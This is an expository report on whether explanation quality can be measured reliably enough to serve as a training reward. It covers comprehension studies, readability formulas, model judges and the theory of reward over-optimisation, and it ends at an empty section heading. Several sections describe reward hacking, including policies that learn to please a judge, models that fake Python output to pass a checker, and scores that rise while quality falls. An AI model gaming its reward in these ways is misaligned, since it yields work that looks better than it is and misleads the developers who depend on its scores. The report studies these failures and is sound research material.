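# Can explanation quality be measured reliably enough to train against?

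## What explanation quality means and how a measure becomes a reward

Explanation quality is how well a correct text enables its intended reader to answer questions about what it explains, use it, or check it. This matters for language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, because developers train them partly by scoring what they write and adjusting them to produce more of what scores well. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often produce the score by comparing a final answer with the known one or running the code. Explanations can't be checked this way because what matters is their effect on the reader's understanding. Researchers have proposed several substitute measures but disagree about whether any of them is accurate enough to train against.

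### One piece of advice, explained twice

Americans can start drawing Social Security, the state pension, at any age from 62 to 70, and a later start brings a larger monthly payment. Suppose a calculator recommends that a single person wait until 70. One explanation reads: "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." This is smooth and true, but it only repeats the recommendation. A plainer explanation is that this person has a long lifespan and should file late to get bigger monthly payments. Only the plainer explanation lets a reader work out what a person with a short lifespan should do.

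In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested explanations like these on 189 people. They call the empty kind placebic and the useful kind actionable. While practising on ten invented cases, a third of the participants got placebic explanations, a third got actionable ones, and a third got none. Everyone then chose filing ages for ten new cases without help. The actionable group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, the placebic group by 3.05, and the group without explanations by 2.87. The difference between the actionable and placebic groups was statistically significant. The evidence that actionable explanations are better than none is weaker, because the difference in years of error was not significant, though the actionable group did earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy.

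The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the software agent that gave them. Participants who performed well tended to rate the explanations as more helpful, so the ratings reflected something about the reader but little about which kind of explanation the reader had seen.

Every explanation in the pension experiment was correct. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) compared a correct explanation with a wrong one. In the study, 149 trainee primary school teachers each watched one of two short videos about force, with the same speaker and style of drawings. One gave Newton's account, in which a force changes an object's motion. The other taught a common misconception, that a moving object stores force and stops when the store runs out. The scripts were about equally easy to read (35.6 and 33.2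 on LIX, which combines sentence length with the share of long words). Viewers of the wrong video were just as convinced that they had understood as viewers of the correct one. But on a test of correct knowledge, scored from 0 to 1, they went from 0.48 to 0.50, while viewers of the correct video went from 0.45 to 0.63.

So correctness, ease of reading, the feeling of having understood and actual understanding do not always occur together. The feeling deserves particular suspicion because the easiest way to involve readers is to ask them whether an explanation helped. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) studied learners who wrongly believe they have grasped a topic and need no more teaching. In its two experiments, with 244 and 175 participants, people with little prior knowledge, who are the main audience for explanations, were more prone to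 this illusion.

Similar results appear outside physics videos. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday objects such as zips and can openers. The ratings dropped after people tried to write down, step by step, how the objects work. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews evidence that people prefer longer explanations, and that people without advanced training prefer explanations of psychological findings when those explanations include irrelevant neuroscience.

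Ratings are sometimes useful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted the decisions of a simulated AI from graphs with highlighted regions, which were meant to show what the AI had relied on. Their self-ratings correlated with their predictive accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. Ratings might therefore be informative for correct texts, but the pension explanations were also correct, and satisfaction ratings did not distinguish the good ones from the empty ones.

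### Quality depends on the reader

Defining quality by what the reader can do afterwards avoids relying on how the reader feels, but it requires choosing which ability to test. In the study by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. Answering, using and checking are different abilities, so a measure of one may miss the others.

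The definition also makes quality depend on the reader as well as the text. *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of explaining why the sky is blue. A high school student may be best served by hearing that sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules, while a physics graduate may want to know that the scattering varies with the inverse fourth power of the wavelength. Human raters assigned explanations by GPT-4, a model from 2023, to their intended education level only 50% of the time, compared with 79% for texts that people had picked from the web for each level. The raters judged fit while playing the part of a teacher, and no one took a comprehension test.

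Research on learning supports the same point more firmly. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* reviews studies in which readers who knew little about a subject understood more from a fuller text, while readers who already knew a lot did better with a leaner one. Psychologists call this pattern expertise reversal. The finding for knowledgeable readers is less reliable, and in some experiments making a text more or less coherent had no effect. Even so, a score computed from the text alone can't be right for every reader.

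### Five families of measure

A measure, in what follows, is any procedure that gives an explanation a score. The proposals fall into five families.

- Text formulas count surface features. A readability formula, for instance, combines sentence length with the number of syllables per word.
- Model judges are language models that score or compare texts, often with a rubric, meaning a written list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or not met.
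- Human comprehension tests put questions to people who have read the explanation.
- Simulated readers are models built to answer such questions as a human reader would.
- Measures of a second model's success give that model the explanation and record how well it then performs a task.

Some rubrics use graded levels instead of a yes or no. One in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) rates comprehensibility on five levels, from "Highly complex" to "No complexity". The smooth pension sentence would score well on it because restating a recommendation isn't complex.

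Comprehension tests come closest to the definition of quality, and they need a correction for what readers already knew. The usual one is normalized gain, the rise in test score divided by the largest rise that was possible:

g = (post − pre) / (max − pre)

A reader whose score rises from 20% to 80% has gained 60 of 80 available points, so g is 0.75. *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) uses both g and the plain difference in scores to evaluate science news, and introduces a simulated reader to estimate the gain when no human is available.

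*Self-CTRL* (2026) is a clear example of judging explanations by a second model's success, although in this case a model explains its own behaviour. An explanation counts as good if an outside party, human or program, can use it to predict what the model will do. For example, a model might state that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That would be a bad rule for refusing requests, but the statement, if accurate, is a good explanation because anyone can use it to predict refusals. *Self-CTRL* proposes training on the rate of successful predictions.

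### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a question and writes several explanations, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A scorer gives each explanation a number, called the reward. Training then adjusts the policy so that explanations like the high-reward ones become more likely. One common version compares each reward with the batch average. If four explanations receive 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the average is 0.5, so the update raises the probability of the last explanation and lowers the probability of the other three, most strongly for the one that scored 0.2.

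Over many rounds, this raises the expected reward, E[r(x, y)], where x is a question, y is an explanation the policy writes for it, and r is the scorer. The expression has no term for the reader, so readers can influence training only through r.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists the usual sources of reward as human feedback, feedback from another AI, and automatic checkers for fields like mathematics and code. Using human feedback to train explanations would require a very large number of readings. A modest training run might handle 64 questions at a time, sample eight explanations for each, and repeat this 200 times, producing 102,400 texts. Testing comprehension of each text with ten readers would take more than a million readings. The first human study by Soós and colleagues had 30 students read 30 texts each, for a total of 900 readings. They judged human testing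 too expensive to apply to every generated article, so they used their simulated reader instead.

Speed is a separate problem. The policy changes with every update, so each batch must be scored before the next can begin. If a round of human testing took a week, 200 updates would take almost four years. In practice, developers usually collect a limited number of human judgments, train a model to imitate them, and use that model to score the policy's outputs.

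### Proxies, validity and reliability

Any score practical enough to use in training is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality we want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score in ways that leave that quality unchanged or make it worse. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a model that "learns to please the reward model or human evaluators" and neglects the actual task.

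The pension advice shows how little this can take. The Flesch Reading Ease formula, in which a higher score means easier text, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The formula was designed for whole passages, but it can also score a single sentence. The smooth, empty explanation has 14 words and 25 syllables and scores about 42. The useful one, in its original wording, scores about 74, so the formula happens to rank them correctly. Rewording the empty one as "Filing at 70 pays this person the most in the long run" cuts it to 12 words and 16 syllables and raises its score to about 82. It now scores higher than the useful one but still doesn't explain why anyone should wait until 70. A policy with this formula as its reward could learn such rewordings without intending to cheat, if it produced a few by chance and training reinforced them.

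Psychologists have long judged tests by their reliability and validity, and both criteria apply to measures of explanation quality. Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when it is repeated or when another rater applies it. Validity is how well it captures what it is meant to capture, which here is the reader's understanding. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that high reliability is necessary for high validity but does not guarantee it. For example, a judge that always picked the longer of two texts would be perfectly reliable but would not help identify the better explanation.

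When a judge's scores are used as a reward, a consistent bias is probably more dangerous than a fair amount of noise. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to model judges, separates random errors from systematic ones. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of scores, so an unreliable judge mostly makes training slower and noisier. A systematic error, such as a preference for longer explanations, shifts scores in the same direction every time, so the policy will learn it along with everything else the judge rewards.

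Validity also depends on how a score is used. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) summarises the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which tie validity to how well theory and evidence support a particular interpretation and use of the scores. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, adds that an instrument with adequate validity in one context may lack it in another, so researchers must examine it again whenever the context changes. Turning a measure into a reward is a large change of context, because the measure starts to shape the texts it scores instead of only describing texts that people or models wrote for other purposes.

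Every measure needs to be tested for whether its score tracks understanding, both in ordinary texts, written without the score in mind, and in texts that a policy has written to raise the score. Ordinary texts are much easier to study, because researchers can collect some, score them and compare the scores with how well readers understand them. But a score that tracks understanding in ordinary texts may not do so in a policy's texts. Writers who use short words may also tend to think about their audience, for example, and a policy can learn to use short words without learning to consider its readers. To find out, researchers have to train a policy on the measure and then assess its explanations with a held-out judge, a human or model that supplied none of the reward. A model judge may share the scorer's biases and miss the problem, so the most convincing check is a comprehension test with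 human readers.

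## Theory: what happens when an imperfect measure is maximised

The score that a measure gives to an explanation has three parts:

S = Q + B + ε

A measure's score can be split into three parts, Q, B and ε. Q is the quality the measure is meant to capture. B is bias, the part of the error that depends on features of the text, such as a bonus for length. ε is random noise, which changes with each use of the measure and averages zero for any text. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) splits a model judge's score in this way. In six of the paper's eight training runs, the score kept climbing while quality levelled off or fell.

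### Noise averages out, bias does not

Because the noise averages zero, the expected score that training raises is

E[S] = E[Q] + E[B]

The noise has dropped out, so it slows training without favouring any kind of text. A constant bias, such as a judge adding two points to every text, has no effect because training compares each text with the batch average. Bias causes trouble when it is larger for some texts than for others, because the policy can then raise E[B] by writing more of those texts.

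Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect of noise for a checker that passes or fails each output. Let J be the share of good outputs that it passes minus the share of bad outputs that it passes. If p is the probability that the policy produces a bad output, then in their model p changes over time at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. A checker that passes 70% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones has a J of only 0.2, but the bad outputs still die out eventually. At J = 0 nothing improves, and below zero the bad outputs take over. The authors found the same boundary when they trained a model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards.

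Reward errors do more harm in real training runs than in theory, partly because real runs are finite. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a model that scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training without flips. Another model collapsed when only 30% were flipped. In a different study, which used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

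Some errors that look random to a researcher comparing many texts belong in B. A scoring model often gives the same text the same score every time, so scoring it again doesn't remove the error. If similar texts get similar errors, the policy can learn to produce the overrated ones.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can check every answer, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. Moderate random errors delayed training but had little effect on final accuracy. They also tried checkers that passed any answer containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

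The two words had different effects because they came with different kinds of answers. Models that learned to open with "Certainly" still did most sums properly, but they had little reason to improve further once nearly every answer passed. Models that learned to write "python" imitated a computer program and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with "conditional advantage", which is how much better or worse than average the outputs containing a trigger are, judged by the true reward. Triggers that went with bad answers led to collapse if they were common at the start. If they were rare, they tended to disappear during training and did no harm. The checker's overall error rate at the start predicted the outcome poorly.

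### Choosing the best of n texts

The simplest way to maximise a score needs no training. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n texts and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose quality and score both follow a normal distribution, with quality measured in standard deviations from its average, and let r be the correlation between them (not the reward, as before). A text that scores s standard deviations above average then has an expected quality of r × s. So the best-scoring of n texts has an expected quality of

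r × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For n = 100, m(n) is about 2.51. If the noise varies as much as quality does, r is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the chosen text has an expected quality of 1.77. With r = 0.3 the figure is 0.75.

Here, selecting by even the weaker measure improves quality at every n, though more and more slowly, because m(n) grows roughly as √(2 log n). The weaker measure is also easy to strengthen, since averaging ten independent scores for each text cuts the noise variance to a tenth and raises r from 0.3 to about 0.7.

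Suppose the better measure has a flaw: one text in a hundred has a feature that adds 8 points to its score but lowers its quality by 1 point, where a point is one standard deviation of quality. On average, such a text scores 7 points more than an ordinary one. The best of 100 ordinary texts scores about 3.5 points above average, so if the candidates include a text with the feature, it almost always gets the highest score. The chance that n candidates include at least one such text is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

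| n | Chance of at least one flawed text | Expected quality, measure without the flaw | Expected quality, measure with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 95% | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2.3 | 0.1 |

With the flaw, quality peaks at about 0.9 when n is around 15. At n = 300, the chosen text is worse than one picked at random, even though its score is higher than at any smaller n. Quality recovers slightly at n = 1,000 because there are about ten flawed texts, and the better ones among them still tend to score higher. If larger bonuses were possible, increasing n further would select for those bonuses instead of quality.

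The flaw would be easy to miss beforehand. A researcher who compared scores with readers' understanding on 50 ordinary texts would have a 61% chance of seeing no flawed text, and in that case would probably report a correlation close to 0.71.

The frequency of the flaw matters as well as its size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates two small cases exactly, starting from an average true reward of 0.31. When the overrated outputs were rare, best-of-n selection raised the true reward to about 0.68 and then lowered it towards 0.10 as n grew. When the most overrated output was already common, selection lowered the true reward from the start.

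A measure can also fail without a distinct flaw, if it is less consistent about bad answers than about good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct answers whose scores have mean μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers with a lower mean μw but a larger spread σw. The best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one at roughly

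n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the spreads differ by 0.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. So two measures that look similar on average can differ greatly in how much selection they withstand.

### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the historical starting point for measuring this rise and fall in language models. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used one large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, then maximised the proxy's score and tracked the gold model's.

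They plotted the results against the distance from the starting model, which they defined as

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the optimised policy and π₀ the starting one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the texts y that the new policy writes. It is zero if the two policies are identical. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 100 texts gives a KL of 3.6 and a d of 1.9. The gold score R, measured from the starting model's average, followed these curves:

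- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are positive and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, or n of about 150.

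The best-of-n curve also predicted results up to n = 60,000, although Gao and colleagues had chosen its form using data only up to n = 1,000. Larger proxy models and more training data both improved gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy five times as large did not over-optimise more. The gold model was a proxy for people, so the curves don't measure any errors it shared with the smaller proxies or any mismatch between its scores and what readers need.

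*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so leaving that model out doesn't avoid the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far it is worth optimising with a given amount of preference data. In their model the gain in true reward is at most about

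σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the permitted KL, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation has nothing more to gain and risks a decline. Extra data helps slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. This form fitted their experiments closely, even when noise had reversed a third of the labels. They too used a model as the judge of truth, and they selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy.

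### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Ideally, a proxy would be safe however hard a policy optimises it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise. They proved that when all probabilistic policies are available, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank every policy exactly as the true reward does.

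A measure can rank every text correctly and still fail this condition. Suppose a model can write three explanations with true qualities of 0, 1 and 3, and a measure scores them 0, 2 and 3. A policy that writes the best text half the time and the worst half the time has an average quality of 1.5 and an average score of 1.5. A policy that always writes the middle text has a quality of 1 and a score of 2. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore raises the average score but lowers the average quality.

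The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Expected reward is then a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so small shifts in probability can reveal any disagreement between the two rewards. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help, because such shifts are still possible among them.

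With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. In the paper's example, there are three equally important rooms, and each policy is a fixed choice of which rooms a robot cleans. A reward that covers only two of the rooms is unhackable, but a reward that covers only one is hackable, because it favours cleaning that room over cleaning both of the others. A rubric that omits several important criteria has the same weakness as the one-room reward.

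The theorem concerns whether a harmful change exists, not how likely training is to make it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that their standard is too restrictive to be useful. It says a workable definition should start from a reasonable proxy and set a threshold for how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking. The theorem rules out a perfectly safe imperfect measure of explanation quality, but an imperfect measure can still be good enough for a limited amount of training.

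### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers often limit optimisation by subtracting a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximises E[S] − λKL, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this can fail if the errors in the score have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.)

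A policy can then raise its average score by very occasionally producing a text that is vastly overrated. Suppose that under the starting model the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A new policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its texts adds at least about 10 points to its average score, at a KL of 0.15. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 texts, it gains just as much at a KL of 0.0003. The KL penalty is therefore very small, even though nearly all of the policy's texts are no better than before. With normally distributed errors, the 1% policy would need a KL of about 5,000.

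Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. They examined two reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed.

Independence is the weaker assumption. In one of their examples, the scoring errors average zero at every level of quality, but only texts of average quality are scored with any error. Selecting for extreme scores then yields texts of average quality, because only a large error can produce such a score. The authors suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains the decline Gao and colleagues saw.

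Other theoretical work finds that both the tail of the error and its dependence on quality matter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which extreme optimisation is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and adds a benign form. If quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more, the correlation between score and quality disappears among the highest-scoring texts, but their quality keeps rising. So maximising a measure may still lead to the best texts even when the measure no longer distinguishes between them. The paper also constructs a case in which large errors go with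 low quality and a lighter tail makes quality fall faster.

Most measures of explanations can't have a heavy upper tail because their scores have a maximum. A comprehension test score can't exceed 100%, and a rubric score can't rise once the text meets every criterion. Even the Flesch formula has a maximum of about 121, for a text in which every sentence is a single one-syllable word. A maximum score prevents the catastrophic case but not ordinary reward hacking. Egashira and colleagues' checker could only give 0 or 1, and the policy trained on "python" still collapsed.

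### What a usable reward needs

These results leave room for large gains from an imperfect measure under moderate optimisation pressure. The first requirement is that the measure's bias be small on the texts the policy can reach. If the policy constantly writes smooth restatements, a judge's slight preference for them could matter much more than an absurd text that would fool the judge but that the policy never writes. The texts the policy can reach also change during training, so researchers have to measure the bias again on the policy's latest outputs.

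*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad output can hold training back even if it gets only a middling score. If that score is above the policy's current average, the policy moves towards the output and may linger there, even though the best output scores higher. An explanation that merely repeats its conclusion could have this effect under a measure that gives it half marks.

A usable reward also needs an independent check, because the score being maximised doesn't show when quality starts to fall. In the selection example, the score keeps rising after that point. Egashira and colleagues tried switching to a correct checker at intervals. Using it every tenth step was mostly enough to rescue the runs that would have stalled, but preventing collapse required it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct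 answers. A check that only monitors training has less influence, but it can show the developer when to stop.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested, in small simulated environments, a cautious rule for stopping early without such information. The rule prevented the decline in every case but gave up between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and gave no better quality at a given distance from the starting model.

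For explanations, the natural rule is to test readers at intervals and stop training when their scores no longer improve. This requires far fewer readings than using readers to supply the reward. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups' test scores, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 175 readers per group. Testing the starting model and ten later versions would therefore take about 1,900 readings, or four times as many to detect a difference half as large. Testing ten readers on each of the 102,400 texts in the earlier example of a training run would take more than a million.

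## Agreement studies: readability formulas and model judges compared with readers

Researchers have compared many readability formulas, and more recently model judges, with how people read or rate existing texts. Their results depend heavily on which human behaviour they measure.

### What readability formulas count

The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade that a reader must have reached to understand a text:

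grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Take this short explanation: "The kidneys filter waste out of the blood all day; damaged kidneys let some protein escape into the patient's urine; doctors therefore test urine for protein to find early damage." It is a single sentence with 30 words and 45 syllables, so its grade is

0.39 × 30 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 13.8

which corresponds to university. Replacing the two semicolons with full stops gives three sentences of ten words each, and the grade becomes

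0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 6.0

which corresponds to children of 11 or 12. The full stops may help some readers a little, but they can't replace nearly eight years of schooling.

The formula also ignores word order and accuracy. Scrambling the first ten words of the explanation into "Blood the all waste kidneys of day filter out the" leaves their score the same. Changing "damaged kidneys" to "healthy kidneys" makes the explanation wrong but doesn't change its grade.

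These flaws matter less for the formulas' original purpose. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (Cardon and Doğruöz, 2025) dates the field to 1923, when Lively and Pressey used a list of word frequencies to estimate how demanding a textbook's vocabulary was. Most later formulas were also developed to grade school texts, according to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025), although the US Department of the Interior published one for government prose and Flesch-Kincaid dates from a 1975 project for the US Navy. The inventors typically picked a few features that were easy to count, then used regression to find the weights that best predicted people's scores on comprehension tests.

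A formula of this kind can sort existing texts by difficulty because authors tend to use longer words and sentences for harder subjects. The weights describe that tendency, not how much a reader gains when someone shortens the sentences in a particular text, yet researchers often use the formulas to judge such rewriting. The formulas also remain far more popular than newer methods. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, searched for peer-reviewed papers from 2025 that measured readability and found 337 that used formulas and five that used a language model to score texts.

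### Comparing scores with eye movements

Rudolf Flesch wrote in 1948 that data on how easily adults read would be a better basis for a formula than children's answers to test questions, but that nobody had such data. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2026), Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 638 adults, including 278 non-native speakers, as they read news articles in English. Language teachers had written a simplified version of each article. For each of 162 paragraphs, about 106 people read the original and another 106 read the simplified version.

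The researchers measured how long readers looked at each word, how many words they skipped, and how often their eyes jumped back. They then calculated how much effort the simplification saved in each paragraph, and compared this with the change in the paragraph's readability score:

r = correlation of (score of original − score of simplified) with (effort on original − effort on simplified)

Both versions of a paragraph have nearly the same content, so a scoring method can't do well just by recognising difficult topics.

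The study covered 20 methods: six traditional formulas, six large language models, two commercial systems used in schools, and six other programs. Nearly all predicted the savings poorly, and many of the correlations were not statistically significant. Newer methods, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were no better than older ones, including formulas dating back to 1948. The two commercial systems had especially low correlations. The poor results held for native and non-native speakers, for single sentences and whole paragraphs, and for four ways of prompting the language models.

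Simple properties of words did as well as the best of these methods or better. The strongest overall was surprisal, which is how unexpected a word is given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

A small language model supplies the probability p. A word with a probability of 1/32 has a surprisal of 5. Average surprisal fell from 5.01 in the original paragraphs to 4.77 in the simplified ones. Gruteke Klein and colleagues recommend wider use of surprisal as a readability measure, but it would be a risky reward because repetitive text is also highly predictable. The link with difficulty also varies between collections. Sentences from the Simple English Wikipedia had a slightly higher average surprisal than their counterparts from the ordinary Wikipedia, although in about half of those pairs the sentences were badly matched or the Simple English version was no simpler.

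Gruteke Klein and colleagues turned to eye movements partly because they see flaws in the usual measures of readability, comprehension tests and ratings of a text's level. Comprehension tests are the basis of many readability formulas. The weights in Flesch-Kincaid, for example, come from cloze tests, in which readers fill in words missing from a passage. But a comprehension score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the text, and a few questions can't cover everything a reader might understand. Several studies of native-speaking adults found large differences in how easily people read two texts but negligible differences in how well they understood them. Judging a text's level is also difficult, and raters often have only a handful of levels to choose from. Researchers have rarely checked whether raters agree, and found low agreement when they did.

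Some of these objections are weaker when two groups read different explanations and then answer the same questions, because the difficulty of the questions affects both groups. The eye-tracking articles came with such questions, which people could answer from either version. Questions that are too easy or too few can still hide a real difference, so finding no difference on a short test is weak evidence that two explanations are equally good.

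The finding that easier texts barely improve comprehension also weakens the case for eye tracking as a measure of explanation quality. Simplification saved native speakers about 12 milliseconds per word, or less than four seconds over a 300-word explanation. Readers may appreciate that, but for this report's purposes the explanation is better only if they can answer, use or check more than before. Eye movements also reflect interest and familiarity with the topic, as Gruteke Klein and colleagues acknowledge. Their study is therefore strong evidence that the formulas fail to capture reading effort, but only indirect evidence about understanding.

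### Comparing scores with ratings

Cachola and colleagues tested eight formulas on 60 plain-language summaries of scientific papers, which people had rated for reading ease from 1 to 5. Flesch-Kincaid, the most popular formula in research on such summaries, had a correlation of 0.16 with the average ratings, so it accounted for less than 3% of their variance. Five other formulas also had correlations below 0.3. The best two were Dale-Chall (0.37), which counts unfamiliar words, and Coleman-Liau (0.36). These two also did best among the formulas in the eye-tracking study by Gruteke Klein and colleagues, who attributed this to their close link with word length. Vocabulary probably predicts difficulty better than sentence length does, however researchers measure difficulty.

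One summary describes a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. People rated it 4.05 out of 5 on average, but most of the formulas put it at university level or above. The syndrome's long name raises the grade level. The summary also explains that the syndrome is a very serious lung disease, but the formulas can't take definitions into account.

Five language models did better on the same summaries, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.56. These figures are for the best of three prompts, so they somewhat overstate the models' performance. They are also imprecise because there were only 60 summaries. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.36 to 0.71 for the best model and −0.10 to 0.40 for Flesch-Kincaid.

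Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Readability Reconsidered*, testing 15 popular readability metrics and six model-based ones on five datasets. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which reflects how often two rankings order a pair of texts the same way. Leaving ties aside, a value of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on about three pairs out of four. The table shows absolute values for three of the metrics, because some scales run from easy to hard and others the reverse.

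| Texts | What the human label records | Word count | Flesch grade | Model judge without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | Level intended by a science writer | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Literary and informational excerpts | Pairwise judgments by about 1,100 people | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Explanations by GPT-4 | Education level | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Explanations collected by people | Education level | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
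| School science explanations | School grade | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The model judge did best on every dataset, but on GPT-4's explanations its correlation was 0.49, only slightly above the 0.46 for word count. Belem and colleagues attribute this to a length bias: people thought GPT-4's longer explanations were more advanced. A judge could therefore do fairly well on these texts by relying on little except length. In the explanations that people had collected, word count was a poor guide and the judge still reached 0.73, so it must have used something other than length there.

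Belem and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for their labels on 90 explanations and found that vocabulary came up most often. People also justified the higher levels by saying when students would meet the topic in school or university, and the elementary level by pointing to examples and analogies. Formulas capture some of the vocabulary and almost none of the rest. But these reasons concern which audience an explanation would suit, and none of the five sets of labels records whether anyone in that audience understood the text.

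Cardon and Doğruöz studied 600 sentences and 500 paragraphs that people or computer programs had simplified, using human ratings of simplicity, fluency and preservation of meaning. They calculated eight readability formulas and 1,066 other features, such as word frequencies and variety of vocabulary. The strongest correlation with simplicity was about 0.22 for the sentences and 0.30 for the paragraphs. No formula ranked among the ten features most correlated with simplicity for either set. Even the 0.22 is weaker evidence than it appears, because among a thousand independent measures, at least one would probably have a correlation above 0.13 by chance.

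The features had somewhat stronger links with preservation of meaning and with the automatic metrics for evaluating simplification, but no set of scores agreed closely with the others. Cardon and Doğruöz conclude that the field lacks a well-defined construct, meaning a clear account of what its tests are supposed to measure. A simpler text could be one with easier words, one that people call simple, or one that resembles an expert's rewrite. Training a model on any of these scores would adopt one of these definitions by default.

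### Why the two yardsticks give different results

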